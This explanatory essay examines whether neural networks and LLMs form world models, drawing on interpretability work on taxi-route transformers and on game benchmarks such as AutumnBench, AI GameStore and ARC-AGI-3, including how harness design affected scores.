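In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside Vafa's networks in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found, contrary to the earlier conclusion, that the one trained on random walks contains an accurate map. From its activations they could identify nearly every intersection and usually work out which intersection each street leads to. They also "teleported" the taxi by changing its position in the activations to a corner next to the destination. The probability of the correct turn from the new corner rose from 10 to 57 percent on average, so the network uses the map to choose turns.

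The network fails because it loses track of its current location. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, where their signals overlap. On long rides far from the destination, which its training almost never included, the signal for the current intersection weakens and a wrong one can override it. The network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, but success on the hardest detour test rose only from 63 to 72 percent.

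The shortest-route network is another matter.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Random walks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% | Vafa and colleagues |
| Valid routes, half of turns random | 0% | 97% | Vafa and colleagues |
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% | Beckmann and colleagues |
| Streets traced to the right intersection | 23.5% | 89.2% | Beckmann and colleagues |

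The original verdict was therefore right about one network and wrong about the other. The difference probably comes mainly from the training data, since random walks go everywhere, while shortest routes cover a narrow set of sensible trips. Vafa's team saw a similar difference in Othello, where a network trained on random games handled forced moves but one trained on championship games did not. LLMs may have the same problem because people mostly write with a purpose, though their text is also far more varied than taxi routes.

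### Why the two sides talk past each other

People who argue that world models emerge in language models often point to a state they can decode from the network, such as a board or a map. Critics look for rules that the system can apply to a new task. Othello-GPT could meet the first standard but not the second, because a network can track the board and use it to choose legal moves without being able to use it for anything else.

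Both sides also draw more from their tests than the tests can support. A probe alone cannot show that a network uses what the probe finds. Editing is better evidence, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that it establishes an effect over a set of prompts, and that claims about what a model would have done in a particular case are still largely unverifiable. Failures on behavioural tests are ambiguous too. Beckmann and colleagues examined 94 pairs of taxi rides that failed the test of equivalent routes, and the network had correctly placed both taxis at the same corner in every pair. GPT-4's poor score on the seating puzzles could likewise have come from something other than an incoherent world model.

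Othello-GPT has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 squares, and the orbit network was trained only on coordinates. Frontier LLMs train on vastly more varied material, so we can't safely assume that a small network's success or failure on one narrow task applies to them. Llama-2 is a real LLM, but an old one. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others, which found that language models can form a representation from their prompt and still fail to use it when they need it, a problem similar to the taxi network's. In July 2026, Mitchell said in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI systems have emergent computations that are "not easy to find, but they're there". She doubted that anyone had yet worked out the right way to look for them.

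### Is it only hope?

Tenenbaum claimed that developers who train models on prediction can only hope that a world model emerges. The taxi networks support his view that such training doesn't guarantee one. Two networks produced equally valid routes, but only one had a good map, so a developer who checked only the routes could not have told them apart.

Developers can do more than "hope" for a world model, even if they don't build one in by hand. World models do form in networks that nobody designed to have them, at least for small worlds, and researchers can now measure how good these models are and change the training to improve them. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller taxi networks of the same size, both trained on random walks. The network that also had to predict its own next internal state traced streets with 95 percent accuracy, against 82 percent for the one that predicted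 only turns. Nobody has shown that the same methods work on a model of the whole world that people write about, where there is no street map to check the answer against.

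## How well models learn the rules of unfamiliar games

Researchers who invent a game know all its rules, so they can check how much a player has worked out. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes using new games to test whether AI systems can build world models. Tenenbaum is a senior author, and François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, is a co-author. The group argues that most studies look at what a network has absorbed from a huge dataset. They would rather put a system in an unfamiliar environment and see how quickly it learns the rules there.

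In a "novel game" in their sense, some of the rules, objects or goals are hidden or change during play, and the player has to discover them by acting. A new level of an old game does not count. Recall is much less useful in such a game, because a model cannot have read a walkthrough in training. The player also gets too little experience to find a winning strategy by trying millions of moves. General knowledge should still help, just as having played one platform game helps someone learn another faster. The games must be easy for ordinary people to learn, so that human scores make a sensible comparison.

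Ying and colleagues acknowledge that new games stop being new once AI systems have practised on them, so researchers need a way to keep making more. They also acknowledge that a very large network might adapt to a new game by generalizing from patterns, without any model of how the game works. A high score is therefore good evidence of a world model, but not proof.

### AutumnBench and AI GameStore

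Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested five reasoning models and 517 people on AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. Tenenbaum is a co-author. The worlds include growing plants, sandcastles and the strategy game Nim, and 17 of them involve chance. A player first explores a world with no goal or score, and can reset it at any time. The player then faces one of three tasks:

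- choose which of six pictures fills in the hidden part of a scene;
- play a version in which one rule changes partway through, and say when it changed;
- bring part of the grid to a target arrangement, without resetting.

Each world has three tasks, making 129 in all. A player who has only learned how to win would struggle, because the tasks require using the same knowledge to answer different kinds of question. The models were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a version of Qwen3, and they received each grid as a list of colour words. People beat all five models in every world and on every type of task.

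People also reset and waited more often than the models did. Resets made up about an eighth of the distinct actions people took, and waiting to see what would happen made up another eighth. Together, the two made up less than 7 percent for every model. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, which is a sensible way to test one change at a time. The models also tended not to revise a rule after receiving evidence against it.

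The human score overstates how well a typical participant did, though. Twenty people attempted each task, and "human" performance means the 80th percentile of their scores, which the researchers chose because some participants weren't trying. On a pass-or-fail task, this counts as a human success if roughly a fifth of the participants passed. If all 20 guessed which of six pictures was correct, about three would be right. Each model had only one attempt. People probably do outperform the models, which scored lower throughout, but the gap between a model and an average participant must be smaller than the published one.

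In *AI GAMESTORE* (2026), Ying, Truong and colleagues, again including Tenenbaum, tested people and models on simplified versions of 100 popular games from the Apple App Store and Steam. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write these versions, then played them to find and correct problems. Each of 106 people played ten games, for two minutes per game. Seven models played the same games. For the models, the games paused every second so that they could choose their next moves. The models also received a description of each game and could keep notes.

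The best model's geometric mean score across the games was 8.5 percent of the human median. Very low scores pull a geometric mean down sharply. Suppose a model scored 25 percent of the human median on 65 games and the minimum of 1 percent on the other 35. Its geometric mean would be about 8 percent, although its ordinary average would be nearly 17. The real results were similar, with the models making almost no progress on 30 to 40 percent of the games and reaching 10 to 30 percent of the human level on most of the others. They did worst on games that demanded memory, planning or learning how an unfamiliar world works. Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games.

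These published gaps were measured on older models. The five models tested on AutumnBench all date from 2025, and the strongest in the GameStore study were from the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Neither study includes a model from autumn 2026, by which time scores on a similar test had risen from almost zero to almost perfect.

### Learning at human speed

*Reason to Play* (Csaba, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a third study co-authored by Tenenbaum, gave a more favourable picture of LLMs. It used recordings of 32 people who had learned simple video games in a brain scanner. The games showed coloured squares on a grid, and players had to find out what each colour did. The researchers gave the same games to eight reasoning models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families. They also tested two agents that use only reinforcement learning and another agent called EMPA.

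EMPA, the Explore–Model–Plan Agent, is close to a working version of Tenenbaum's theory. It uses Bayesian inference to update how likely each possible rule of a game is, and plans by simulating the effects of its actions. Its designers gave it a big head start by supplying the full range of rules that games of this kind can have, so it only had to work out which ones applied.

Csaba and colleagues mainly compared how many steps each player needed before first winning a level. They scored each agent by how much its distribution of results differed from the human distribution, with zero meaning identical. DeepSeek V4-Pro was closest at 0.28. EMPA scored 0.49, worse than all but one of the reasoning models, and the two reinforcement-learning agents scored above 3 because they needed far more experience.

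Levels that a player never wins have no first win to count, so the share of levels solved also matters. People solved 75 percent of levels, the best reasoning model (DeepSeek V3.2) 65 percent, and EMPA 64 percent. The smallest Qwen model solved 11 percent. V4-Pro, whose learning speed was closest to people's, was not among the top three for levels solved.

The reasoning models had help as well. In the main runs, their instructions described in general terms how grid games work and gave hints about discovering rules. The models also received each object's colour and position as text, so they didn't have to interpret an image.

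The reasoning models differed most clearly from people after the first win. People needed a median of 32 steps for each later win on the same level and EMPA needed 34, while the reasoning models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated the route that had worked before, even when their written reasoning had described a shorter one. For example, a model would go to the door, then the key, then the door again, when it could have fetched the key first. The larger Qwen models did this less, and DeepSeek's models almost never did it.

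The researchers then fed the models the screens people had seen, and used the models' activations to predict the people's brain activity. These predictions were about ten times better than those based on the reinforcement-learning agents. But the models were only reading the state of the game at that point, without planning or choosing a move. Cutting the history they could see to a tenth made little difference. The match therefore concerns how models and brains represent the current scene, and is little evidence of whether they learn or plan alike.

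This study is the most awkward of the three for Tenenbaum. Most of the reasoning models, which got much of their general knowledge from text, learned at a more human pace than EMPA, an agent built on his principles and given the right kinds of rules. But once EMPA knew the rules, it used them efficiently, an advantage he would expect of a structured model.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes its test of unfamiliar games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and simple physics. The foundation says that people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished all its levels.

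The score depends on action efficiency, or how few moves a player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the AI system takes a actions, then:

level score = (h / a)²

A system that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 therefore gets 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than a person, and later levels count for more. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

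In March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. Slowness alone can't explain a score that low, because the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any completed level earns about 4 percent or more. The models were rarely getting past the easy opening levels. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent that spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

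Part of the trouble was the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it sees, remembers and can do. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest parts of the record when it grew too long, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarize old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 percent.

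Chollet accepted part of this criticism. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he said a harness built for the benchmark is off limits, but general settings available to every customer are fair. ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the other uses the developer's own memory features.

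ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model plays under the same conditions. OpenAI's seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since a person playing a game can remember what they were thinking a minute ago.

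With OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient in their actions even after machines could finish the games. But the 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while human players received about $13 for each game they tried.

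Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores, with the dates in 2026:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

### The models Astra wrote for itself

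Astra's notes look surprisingly like the structured models Tenenbaum describes. For each game, Astra made up a shorthand to record where objects were, how they affected one another and which actions to take in what order. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gives the turn number, the player's position, whether they are carrying anything and which way they face. Another lists, in order, the changes to make to two coloured mechanisms.

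In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a pathfinding program, then added others for combat and patrol movements. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is close to the model synthesis architecture, in which a mind builds a small, temporary model for the problem at hand. But the human players had no such tools, so the test doesn't compare Astra with people on equal terms.

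The notes probably helped Astra. With the standard harness, they were the only part of its earlier thinking that it could look back on, so it could use its earlier conclusions about the rules only if it had written them down. The 99.9 percent result is harder to interpret because OpenAI's harness carries Astra's reasoning forward in a form that ARC Prize can't read. Astra may have used the same kind of model of the game there, but the score alone doesn't show whether it did.

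### What is left of the claim about generalization

Tenenbaum's third claim was that systems trained mainly on prediction generalize weakly and unpredictably to unfamiliar situations. The best models no longer generalize weakly on this kind of test. ARC Prize says that ARC-AGI-3 required AI to "efficiently synthesize causal world models" and achieve goals without specific instructions, and that Astra "clears this bar". ARC Prize adds that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

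The games may no longer have been unfamiliar, since developers had months to train models on imitations of them. *ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. Its evidence was that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' number code for colours when the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The foundation tried to prevent a repeat by keeping the scored games private and making them different from the public ones, and it reports no similar sign for Astra. Practice on imitations could still have taught models general habits, such as how to explore a grid.

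The research group Epoch AI tested models on *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure commercial card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. The models played it repeatedly and kept notes. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* found almost no improvement over as many as 30 rounds, and took this as evidence that AI systems were still limited by their training data. That conclusion was soon outdated. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that since Astra's release, frontier models have on average beaten the median human player. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 met five more of the game's 21 objectives in one setting when it had ten rounds to play instead of two. Models receive the rulebook, so the game tests learning a strategy more than discovering rules, but the results suggest that the improvement extends beyond ARC's own games.

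The evidence for "unpredictably" is stronger. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier set of static puzzles, but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. A developer could not have predicted the second score from the first. Changing Astra's harness raised its score by 37 points.

ARC-AGI-3 also rewards only winning. The Othello studies found that a network may learn only as much about the board as its task requires, and a game-playing model could do the same. AutumnBench would be a more revealing test for Astra and its rivals because it includes randomness and changing rules, and uses several kinds of question about the same world.

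### What reinforcement learning adds

Astra's success does not show that next-token prediction is enough by itself. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026, base LLMs, which answer without first reasoning through the problem, did poorly even on the original ARC puzzles from 2019. Progress came with reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning, usually on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics and code. Learning from whether an attempt worked is closer to Tenenbaum's account of how children learn than predicting text is.

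Astra scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". This result doesn't isolate the effect of prediction, because the model had already completed all of its training, including reinforcement learning. Separating the two effects would require testing the same network before and after reinforcement learning, on the same games and with the same harness.

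The result still gives defenders of scaling considerable support. Reinforcement learning is also a simple rule that improves with more data and computing power, and it doesn't require engineers to write a model of objects and causes by hand. The ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore count against Tenenbaum's doubts about scaling in general much more than against his doubts about predicting text.

### Progress outside games

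AI systems have also made rapid progress on problems that nobody designed as tests. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions an example that Steve Hsu published in late 2025, in which an automated system built on reasoning models found a new result in quantum physics. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks of points and lines. So the same model could do research mathematics and still do badly at simple puzzle games, though partly because of the harness.
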